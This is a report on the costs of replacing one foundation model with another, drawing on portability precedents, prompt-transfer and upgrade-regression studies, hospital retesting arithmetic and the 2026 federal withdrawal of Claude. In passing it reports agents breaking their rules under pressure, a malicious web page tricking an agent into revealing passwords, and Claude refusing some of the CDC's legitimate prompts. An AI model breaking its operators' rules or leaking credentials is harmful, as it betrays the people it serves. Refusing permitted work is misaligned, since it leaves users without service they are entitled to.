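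By 2022, governments in 49 countries had adopted open banking policies. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Buchak and Gornall (2021) found that venture-capital investment in fintechs rose by 50% after adoption, and by more where the policy was more comprehensive. In a discussion of the study, Zeng, an economist at Wharton, questioned whether such investment is a good measure of entry. Open banking gives fintechs more data, but it may give their competitors the same data, so it need not make any of them more profitable. In a later version of the paper, which has the same title and uses British data, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024) report that countries where consumers trust fintechs were more likely to adopt open banking. Fintechs might have grown faster in those countries even without it.

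Ma's *Open Banking and Competition in Banks and Fintech* avoids some of this difficulty by making a narrower comparison, between countries where a finance app was authorised to use bank data and countries where the same app was not. This removes the effect of anything that improved the app everywhere, such as a redesign. Access to bank data improved the apps' performance, especially for lending and investment apps during the pandemic. This is good evidence that the data was useful to newcomers, but it does not show that customers switched banks, because an app can do well without its users leaving theirs.

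Ma cites 15.1 million users of open banking in Britain and more than two billion API calls a month. In the British data studied by Babina and colleagues, consumers use open banking to get financial advice and credit, and small businesses use it to start borrowing from fintechs. Ryan and Mukherjee (2026) compared countries in *Open banking and digital financial inclusion* and found that open banking increased the share of adults who make or receive digital payments, especially among less-educated adults. They found no significant effect on the number of online banking transactions.

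It is uncertain whether data sharing lowers what borrowers pay. The Philadelphia Fed's *Who Benefits When Banks Must Share Your Data* explains that a fintech normally risks lending to people whom a better-informed bank has already rejected. Shared data reduces that risk and lets the fintech compete harder. But the benefit to consumers depends on how competition then develops, and a lender with more data may also charge some people more.

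### The portability right in the GDPR

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any company that holds personal data. Since May 2018 it has let people obtain the data they gave a company, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. The company must send the data directly to a competitor where this is technically feasible, but the competitor does not have to accept it.

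Researchers can hardly isolate the effect of the GDPR's right to data portability on switching or prices, because it began throughout the EU on the same day as the rest of the GDPR, which also affected competition. The most useful studies instead test what companies hand over. In *The right to data portability in practice*, Wong and Henderson (2019) made 230 requests to a wide range of organisations. They received files in many formats, some of which did not meet the legal requirement, and some organisations confused portability with other data rights.

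Syrmoudis and colleagues (2021), in *Data Portability between Online Services*, examined data export and import at 182 online services, including the 100 most visited websites in Germany. The most popular services exported more data than less popular ones and offered more ways to import it. Syrmoudis and colleagues think large companies were willing to export data because they risked little by doing so, since no working system existed for direct transfers and competitors could not easily import the data.

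These studies tested compliance and were run by researchers who knew their rights, so they don't measure how many ordinary people use Article 20 or switch services because of it. The right belongs only to individuals, so a hospital could not use it to recover its own prompts and test cases from an AI provider.

### What a foundation-model deployment has in common with these cases

| Case | How standard the item is | One-off or continuous | Who runs the process | Who enforces it |
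|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Identical everywhere | One-off | The operators, usually through a shared system | Telecoms regulator, with a deadline |
| Records between hospitals with the same vendor | Standard within one vendor's system | Continuous | The vendor and the hospitals | Nobody needs to, since the vendor gains from it |
| Bank account data | Fairly standard where countries specify an API | Continuous | Banks and authorised apps | Financial or competition regulators |
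| Personal data under Article 20 | Varies by company | Usually one-off | Each company separately | Data protection authorities |
| Foundation-model deployment | Prompts and logs are mostly text, but behaviour differs by model | One-off move, continuous monitoring | Mostly the deployer | Mostly contracts |

Phone number portability provides the strongest evidence that a mandate can work, but it is the least similar of the three cases to switching AI models. A number rings the same phone whichever company carries the call, and one test call shows whether the move succeeded. A hospital can copy its prompt for discharge summaries exactly, but given the same instruction to "list every change in medication", the new model may leave out medicines that a doctor stopped. The hospital would find this out only by checking summaries. A regulator can therefore set a one-day deadline for moving a phone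 number, but for an AI model it could set such a deadline only for handing over the files.

Monitoring a deployed model is more like open banking. If a hospital has continuous access to its own requests and answers, it can send copies of the same notes to a second AI model and compare the summaries before it switches any patient's care to that model. An export on the last day of a contract comes too late for this comparison. Experience with open banking also suggests that newcomers will build useful tools on such access even if few customers leave their main supplier.

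A deployer can manage a switch more easily than most of these customers. A hospital can keep its prompts and test cases on its own computers from the start, so it never has to request them. It depends on the provider only for what it has stored there. Article 20 illustrates the risk for that material, because a right to files in any reasonable format does little if the next service cannot read them.

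The cases differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most. The evidence on speed is better, because Britain and Colombia shortened the wait without changing what customers transferred. That evidence is relevant to a hospital with 60 days to replace an AI model, though the hospital would spend most of the wait on its own testing.

Customers also need to know which service is worse. The Americans who left AT&T could hear their calls drop, and *Consumer Reports* published ratings of every major network. But a doctor who reads AI summaries one at a time would probably not notice that one in a thousand contains an invented dose.

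## Tests and usage data on changing one foundation model for another

When a hospital switches AI models, it needs to know which of the things it built around the old model it can take along and which will still work with the new one.

### What a hospital can take and what still works

Suppose the hospital has extended its summary button so that the software also looks up laboratory results, searches the hospital's treatment guidelines and stores each ward's preferred summary layout.

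| Item | Can the hospital take it? | Does it work with another model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | Usually, but the quality of the answers may change |
| Tool definitions | Yes | Mostly, after reformatting |
| Fine-tuned weights | Not from a closed provider | No, they fit one base model |
| Embeddings | Usually | Only alongside the embedding model that made them |
| Stored memory | Usually, as text | Yes, but the answers may differ |
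| Safety filters | Its own, but not the provider's | Partly, since the hospital tuned them to the old model's errors |
| Test sets | Yes | Yes |

A tool definition briefly describes an action the model can trigger in the software, such as fetching a blood test result, and the information the model must supply. The definition is easy to transfer to a new model, but that model may call the tool at the wrong time or not at all.

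Fine-tuned weights are adjustments to one particular base model and can't be used directly with another. *Cross-LoRA* proposes a way to convert them between models, but it needs the weights of both models, which a customer of closed providers doesn't have. A related technique stores a user's preferences as learned numbers instead of written instructions. Zhao, Gao and colleagues note in *Don't Start Over* that these numbers become obsolete when the model is upgraded, and propose an adapter to avoid full retraining.

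Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent passages of text, so that software can find the guideline closest in meaning to a question. Each embedding model arranges its numbers differently, so the hospital cannot compare lists from different models and has to process all its guidelines again if it changes embedding models. But it can often keep the old embedding model and replace only the model that writes the summaries.

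Stored memory is mostly text. The Data Transfer Initiative worked with the AI company Inflection on a common format for conversation histories, but warns that another model may behave differently when given the same history.

Providers also keep a temporary cache of text they have recently processed and charge less to use it again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compares the price of continuing a long conversation with one provider to the price of moving it to another. For a history of 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the first request to the new provider cost about 25 times as much as a cached request to the old one. The difference came from the cache, without which the old provider would have charged more than the new one. The cost matters little for discharge notes, which are short.

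The size of code changes gives a rough idea of how much work each item adds. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied changes that developers made on the code-sharing site GitHub after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announced a model's retirement. The median change added 6 lines to programs that used only prompts, 63 to those with tools, 155 to those that searched documents and 693 to those with fine-tuned models. Only 62 changes involved fine-tuning, so the last figure is uncertain. Line counts also leave out the time people spent checking the new model's answers.

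### How well prompts and agents transfer

Studies of prompt transfer seem to disagree, partly because they use different baselines. Suppose a new model gets 80% of summaries right with a plain prompt, 82% with the prompt that the hospital tuned for its old model, and 87% with one tuned for the new model. Reusing the old prompt is a 2-point gain if a study compares it with the plain prompt, but a 5-point loss if the study compares it with the prompt tuned for the new model.

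Giving a model a prompt optimised for a different model mostly has a small effect, which can be positive or negative, compared with the receiving model's ordinary performance. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tests 49 such combinations. Performance on chess puzzles improved in 31, worsened in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses 400 difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, and finds that borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually also improved the performance of Llama and GPT-4.1, though by less, and worsened it in a few cases.

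The loss from reusing an old prompt looks worse when the comparison is with a prompt tuned for the new model. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss as common and severe. It also reports that a tool it introduces, which rewrites prompts automatically, consistently improved accuracy.

A prompt fitted closely to one model may be especially likely to fail on another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cuts the worked examples in prompts down to the minimum that one model needs, then tests the shortened prompts on five other models. Prompts shortened for one Gemma model averaged 96.7% on the other five, but the prompt shortened for a Qwen model failed on all five. A hospital that trims its prompts to save money could therefore make it harder to switch models later.

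Agents, which carry out several steps and use tools, bring the added risk that they will break their rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measures how often agents still followed their rules after pressure to break them. The rate was 97.1% on Gemma, 94.5% on DeepSeek and 93.8% on GLM. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance, but a move from Gemma to GLM would more than double violations, from 29 per thousand to 62.

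A newer model from the same provider can also fail at tasks the older one handled. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model name. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Upgrade and test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
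|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5, specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made answers to some questions reliably worse, even where the average improved. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so routine work would probably change less. Still, the hospital can learn little about its own summaries from a provider's announcement that a model is better on average.

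The decline in the last row nearly disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored superficial differences in layout. A doctor reading the summary might not notice such differences, but software that copies each medicine into the patient's record might reject the answer.

### How much rewriting helps

Amazon researchers report similar trouble with formats in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026). They adapted prompts that extract product details from a large shopping catalogue. The task descriptions transferred well between models, but the required output format and each provider's conventions needed adjusting. Their program keeps the task description fixed, tries different versions of the rest, and rejects any that produce unreadable output.

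On Amazon's Nova Lite, a standard prompt scored 75.1% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong entries. Rewriting the prompt automatically raised the score to 76.5%, and rewriting by human experts raised it to 76.6%. Automatic rewriting added 1.4 points on Nova Pro and 0.5 on Nova Premier, and it cut manual rewriting by 97%. It therefore seems worth doing because it takes little manual work, although there was little lost performance to recover in this case.

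Verint, which makes customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a live service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose a successor in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. They first dropped two open models from OpenAI that could not reliably produce the required format. Most of the remaining candidates, when given the prompt written for the old model, answered better than it did. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for instance, scored about 13 points higher than the old model on Verint's own questions and 8 points higher on a public test. Amazon's Nova Micro scored about 9 points lower on Verint's questions. Several attempts to rewrite the prompt for another candidate, Nova 2 Lite, produced no clear improvement.

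Verint chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite for handling files. It could leave Anthropic with no apparent loss of quality, largely because the Anthropic model it was replacing was rather weak by then. Verint's own test set had only 51 questions, so the evidence is thin. A hospital that has to leave the best available model could fare worse.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to change models for the first time. It cut this to a couple of weeks by using a set of tests and a guide to rewriting failed prompts.

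### What shared interfaces and the Model Context Protocol cover

Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's API format, and the marketplace OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through one API. In the best case, the hospital can switch models by changing only an address, a password and a model name.

Two models can accept the same format but support different settings. Kim found that some replacement models rejected the old way of limiting an answer's length, or any change to the setting that controls randomness. Requests that used those settings failed even though the developer had updated the model's name correctly.

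The same open-weight model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists the risks as timeouts, badly formed output, shortened input, billing problems and changes in quality. In the OpenRouter data collected for *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), about 14% of hosts were more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model.

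Developers can add a layer of their own software that hides the differences between providers. Only 3% of the changes in Kim's data involved programs that already had such a layer, and 70% of those came after the old model had shut down, about the same share as for other programs. Kim concludes that a layer makes the change smaller but doesn't make it happen sooner. The raw figures don't clearly support the claim about size. The median change was 20 lines with a layer and 8 without, perhaps because programs with layers are more complicated.

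The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how AI applications connect to outside tools and data. For example, a small program connected to a hospital's laboratory system lists the available functions and the information each one needs, and any compatible application can use them. The hospital can therefore keep the same connection when it changes models.

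Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare MCP with seven other protocols for agents. They find that MCP has no way for agents to message or discover each other or to manage stored memory, and that it doesn't interoperate with the other protocols. Google's Agent2Agent protocol supports messaging but not memory management. Neither protocol can ensure that a new model will choose the right laboratory test.

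### How many customers use several models, and how often they leave

Usage records are more reliable than surveys on this question, because a company that has only tried a second model may say it uses both. Demirer and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, combined OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud customers. The share of Azure customers using several models in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Yet most of the customers using several models relied on one for more than 90% of their use, which looks more like experimentation than a working backup.

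*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports similar results from OpenRouter data up to April 2026. In the latest month, 35.8% of applications used at least two models. This share may overstate independence from providers, because two models from the same company count as two.

Customers adopt new models quickly. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February of that year. But many customers seem to stay with their provider. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models hardly fell. Kim found that customers also tended to stay with their provider after a model was retired. Among changes that named the new model, only 8% moved to another provider, and a further 16% added a second provider. Developers whose programs had broken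 were no more likely to leave than others.

Despite this loyalty, market shares changed considerably, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Total use was growing fast, so a provider could gain share from new customers and new projects without taking many existing ones from its rivals, as the theory of switching costs predicts.

Why customers stay with a model is less clear. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost roughly 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet closed models kept about 60% to 75% of OpenRouter use for most of 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes such premiums partly to the cost of migration. But OpenRouter users can change models very easily, so their willingness to pay more probably reflects quality that tests don't measure more than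 the cost of migration. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro although it cost more and scored lower on a coding test, and suggests brand or better integration with coding tools as other explanations.

In *State of AI*, researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z found that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than later users did (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). The model may have suited their work, or they may have built too much around it to leave. The data cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

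These sources contain little information about hospitals. OpenRouter serves mostly developers and young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of its recent use. The Azure data cover a limited range of models, and Kim's data cover only public code. Companies that buy directly from Anthropic or Google are largely absent from the data, as are government bodies such as the Pentagon, which had to replace Claude in 2026. A hospital that gets its model through a health-record vendor would not appear as a separate customer.

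### Customers who move late and without testing

Kim estimates that 82% of changes away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Of the genuine changes made after shutdown, the reviewers classed 40% as repairs, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up. On these figures, only about a third of all changes were clearly repairs.

Some failures were hard to notice. When one program that identified dog breeds lost access to its model, it answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A summary button that showed an empty list of medication changes after an error would be far more dangerous.

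A year's notice may be long enough to change developers' behaviour when six months is not, but the evidence comes mainly from one product. After OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, about 14% of changes came late, compared with 79% to 97% for Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice. For OpenAI products with about six months' notice, the share ranged from 59% to 97%. The Assistants API change also required developers to rewrite code, which may have made them plan ahead.

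Only 4.5% of the messages developers attached to their changes mentioned a test suite or other evaluation. Most of these programs were probably less critical than a hospital's.

### What retesting would cost the hospital

Suppose that 95% of the old model's summaries are acceptable, and the hospital wants to know whether the new model manages only 93%. It decides to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If doctors check a separate random sample from each model, the number of summaries needed per model is approximately

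n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.93, n is about 2,200. The last column below assumes that a doctor needs five minutes to check a summary against the notes.

| Fall in accuracy | Summaries per model | Doctors' time for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | About 430 | About 70 hours |
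| 95% to 93% | About 2,200 | About 370 hours |
| 95% to 94% | About 8,200 | About 1,400 hours |

One doctor working 40 hours a week would need just over nine weeks to detect the fall to 93%, slightly longer than the 60 days' notice Anthropic gives. If the hospital checked only 300 summaries per model, it would miss the fall more than four times out of five.

If the hospital has already checked 2,200 of the old model's summaries, it needs to check only the new model's. It can also save time by giving both models the same notes. If only the old model succeeds on 4% of notes and only the new one on 2%, the hospital needs about 1,200 notes instead of two samples of 2,200, which roughly halves the reading. Using the same notes saves almost nothing if the two models' failures are unrelated.

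Automatic grading is of limited help because graders make errors. Verint's best AI grader accepted about 90% of correct answers on its own questions, but also 38% of wrong ones. With such a grader, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% would appear as a fall from 87.9% to 86.8%. To detect that difference, the hospital would need about 15,500 graded summaries per model, even if it knew the grader's error rates exactly. Verint estimated those rates from 55 answers that people had checked, and the true share of wrong answers accepted could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%. AI models can grade thousands of summaries cheaply, and newer graders may be more accurate, but doctors would still have to check enough summaries to measure the grader's error rates.

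Rare errors are even harder to detect. If a model invents a drug dose in one summary out of a thousand, doctors must read about 3,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. To detect a rise from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, they would need about 23,500 summaries from each model. Hospitals are unlikely to do this before every switch, so they would have to rely on automatic checks for implausible doses, doctors reading each summary, and pooling results with other hospitals.

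### Whether AI agents could replace a mandate

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* argues that AI will itself make systems interoperable. An agent can read the descriptions of two data formats, work out which fields correspond and write the code to convert one into the other. If a company offers no API, the agent can use its website as a person would. The paper cites a test of website tasks on which agents' success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. If connecting systems becomes this easy, a company gains little from keeping its formats private.

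American vendors of electronic health records must provide full exports, and an agent could do much of the work of translating each vendor's tables. It could also convert a hospital's tool definitions and rewrite its prompts for a new AI provider.

Sharma and colleagues object to translation between systems as a long-term solution. Translators can break when a format changes, and they give attackers another way in. The number of translators also grows quickly, with 28 needed to connect every pair of eight protocols. Agents weaken the objections about format changes and the number of translators, since they can write a new translator whenever one is needed. The security problem remains, and *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* itself warns that a malicious web page could trick an agent into revealing passwords. A mistranslated allergy record could also harm a patient before anybody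 notices.

Lack of access is another obstacle. An agent cannot export a fine-tuned model that the provider never releases, and many companies' terms of service forbid automated access. Vendors can also block automated access, as PointClickCare did with its puzzle screens. Better agents may solve such puzzles, but a hospital would be reluctant to depend on software that breaks its supplier's rules. Agents therefore reduce the need for regulators to specify a common format but make a legal right of access more valuable.

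### Which costs a mandate could lower

A mandate could remove export fees, require usable files and stop providers from forbidding automated transfer. A common request format would save some programming, although programs that use only prompts typically need very little change already. A mandate could also require longer notice, or a period when both the old and new models are available, so the hospital can run the same notes through each.

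Most of the remaining work is retesting and retraining, which the hospital must do because the models differ. A shared API cannot remove these differences, and forcing providers to make their models behave alike would make the choice between them pointless. Checking would probably take longer, at 370 hours, than changing the connection, unless the hospital had fine-tuned its model or built many tools around it.

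Export rules can still reduce the work of retesting. If the hospital can retrieve two years of notes, summaries and doctors' corrections, it has a good idea of how often the old model failed and doesn't have to assemble thousands of cases to test the new one. Doctors still have to judge the new model's summaries. For this purpose, the export needs to include the corrections and the exact model version behind each summary, which a rule that covers only prompts and answers might leave out.

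## Two forced withdrawals of AI models in 2026

In 2026 the United States government twice forced organisations to give up AI models at short notice. In February it ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, giving the Pentagon six months to do so. In June an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. Both events count as safety switching, because users had to leave a model that the government no longer trusted or that the provider had withdrawn. Neither began with a deployer finding dangerous errors, such as invented drug doses in a hospital's summaries.

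The Pentagon's experience shows that a very large organisation can replace its main AI model within a year. Like a medical case report, which describes a single patient in detail, it can prove that something is possible and suggest how it happened, but it can't show how common the problem is or what would have happened under a different approach. The Pentagon is also a poor guide to how long a hospital would need, because it has far more money and bargaining power, and far stricter security rules.

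### The dispute over Claude

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

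Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

The Pentagon believed the government, not a private company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said the two categories had considerable grey areas, and thought it unworkable to negotiate each use with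 Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block one. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

The worry about blocked requests had some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. But the Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions, and the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a copy of the model once the Pentagon had installed it.

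On 27 February President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created for the danger that an adversary might sabotage military systems. Fortune (2026) called the move unprecedented. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

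### Estimates from minutes to 18 months

Estimates of how long the replacement would take varied widely, largely because people were estimating different things. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, exchanging one model for another on a classified network takes minutes. The article cited a person close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on military networks, who said it was simple to swap models and install new ones.

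In the same article, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described software changes inside the Pentagon as "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

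The longest estimate came from unnamed Pentagon staff who used Claude. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reports that they expected replacing it to take up to 18 months, including the time needed to rebuild connections to other software and have the altered systems recertified under strict security rules.

All of these people had interests that could have biased their forecasts. Palantir had customers to reassure, and staff who liked Claude had a reason to stress how hard it would be to remove. "Up to 18 months" is also an upper limit, and may apply only to the most difficult systems.

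### What had happened by the autumn

Civilian agencies acted on the order within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day it was issued, and the Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reports that the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services also stopped using it and were switching to rivals such as OpenAI.

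However, it is easier to stop using a model than to replace it. On 2 March HHS was still telling its staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. The agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models.

Contractors also moved quickly. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites one investor who said ten of his companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. An Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members faced cancelled contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray", and did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude's help. The associations were criticising the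 government's measures and did not say how many companies were affected. Still, such confusion is plausible when a ban covers a tool that people use to write software.

The Pentagon took longer. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that the military kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the order, as the phase-out allowed. The Marine Corps told Janes on 20 March that it would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

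Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September, just after the 180 days had run out. He added that Palantir's work had moved months earlier and that the remaining work would move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. He named the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

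If Sankar is right, the whole process took at most seven and a half months, so the 18-month estimate was too pessimistic. But he and Michael both had reasons to describe it as painless. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic, and Sankar said in the same interview that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Neither gave error rates from before and after the change, and users could easily have missed a small drop in accuracy.

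Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. That may well be true, because models improved considerably between February and September. A replacement could therefore be better than the old model even if switching caused some losses, much as Verint found when it replaced an ageing Claude model in its customer-service software.

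One official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, including API access, agents and a connection to the user's inbox. The comparison therefore suggests that the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model, and it reveals little about Claude's replacements.

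### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other providers, so the phase-out could continue.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and that the designation did not fit the law Hegseth had used. The evidence included an email that Michael sent to Anthropic the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

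The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the second law, refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable to fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November.

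Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to use Claude again. Litigation was also much slower than the switch, which is the more useful lesson for a deployer. The California ruling came almost exactly six months after the order, when most of the work had probably already moved.

### Ninety minutes' notice in June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict who may receive American technology, to Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not sort its customers by nationality in that time. It restored them on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026).

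This was a mild test because the models had been public for only three days, and few deployers could have rebuilt a product or retrained their staff in that time. The order also did not affect Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and customers could still buy models from other providers. A deployer that had moved to Fable 5 on 10 June could therefore go back to whatever it had used on 8 June, if it still had the old prompts and settings. It is unclear how many deployers were using the new models for live work by then, so the case is weak evidence of how much disruption a similar order would cause a year after a model's release.

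It does show roughly what a deployer can do in 90 minutes. At five minutes a summary, one doctor could check 18 of the about 2,200 summaries the hospital would need before the deadline. Checking them all would take the doctor more than four weeks, and by then Fable 5 would have been back for more than a week. In an emergency like this, a hospital can safely switch only to a model it has already tested, or to no model at all.

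The suspension also shows that a customer's ability to keep using a withdrawn model depends on who runs it. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within the deadline because customers reached them through its service. It did not have that control over the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so the Pentagon could keep using them while it looked for a replacement. A hospital that uses a hosted model could lose access as Anthropic's customers did, and an interoperability rule would not change that.

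### Where the time went

Accounts of the Pentagon's switch suggest five sources of delay. The table describes each one but not how long it lasted, because nobody has published how many weeks each took.

| Source of delay | The Pentagon | The June suspension | Would an interoperability rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical connection | Minutes to change the model, much longer to rebuild what surrounded it | Small for anyone returning to an older model | Yes, with the connections and formats |
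| Retesting | Still under way in June | Impossible in 90 minutes | A little, if it covers logs and past corrections |
| Security approval | Required for every new model | Probably already in place for older models | Hardly |
| Staff habits | Users had months of experience with Claude | Only three days to form any | No |
| No approved alternative | Severe on classified networks at first | Older models and rivals remained available | No, though it makes a second model cheaper to keep |

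The lack of an approved alternative seems to have mattered a great deal. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, xAI had just signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems, but sources doubted that it was an equivalent substitute. Gemini and ChatGPT were available only on unclassified networks. OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, but its models still had to pass security reviews.

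The civilian agencies offer a rough comparison with the Pentagon. Several were switching to rival models within days, and they mostly had no classified networks. If connecting a new model were the main difficulty, they should have struggled too. But they had probably built less around Claude than the Pentagon had, so approval may explain only part of the difference.

Security approval and retesting overlap. Before the Pentagon uses any new Claude model in operations, it and its cloud providers test the model's security and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not help run these tests. The Pentagon has to repeat this work even when it upgrades from one Claude model to another. An interoperability rule could require a provider to supply documents in a form that speeds up the review, but the reviewers would still have to examine the new model. Procurement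 rules could help more, because they can require a buyer to approve a second supplier in advance.

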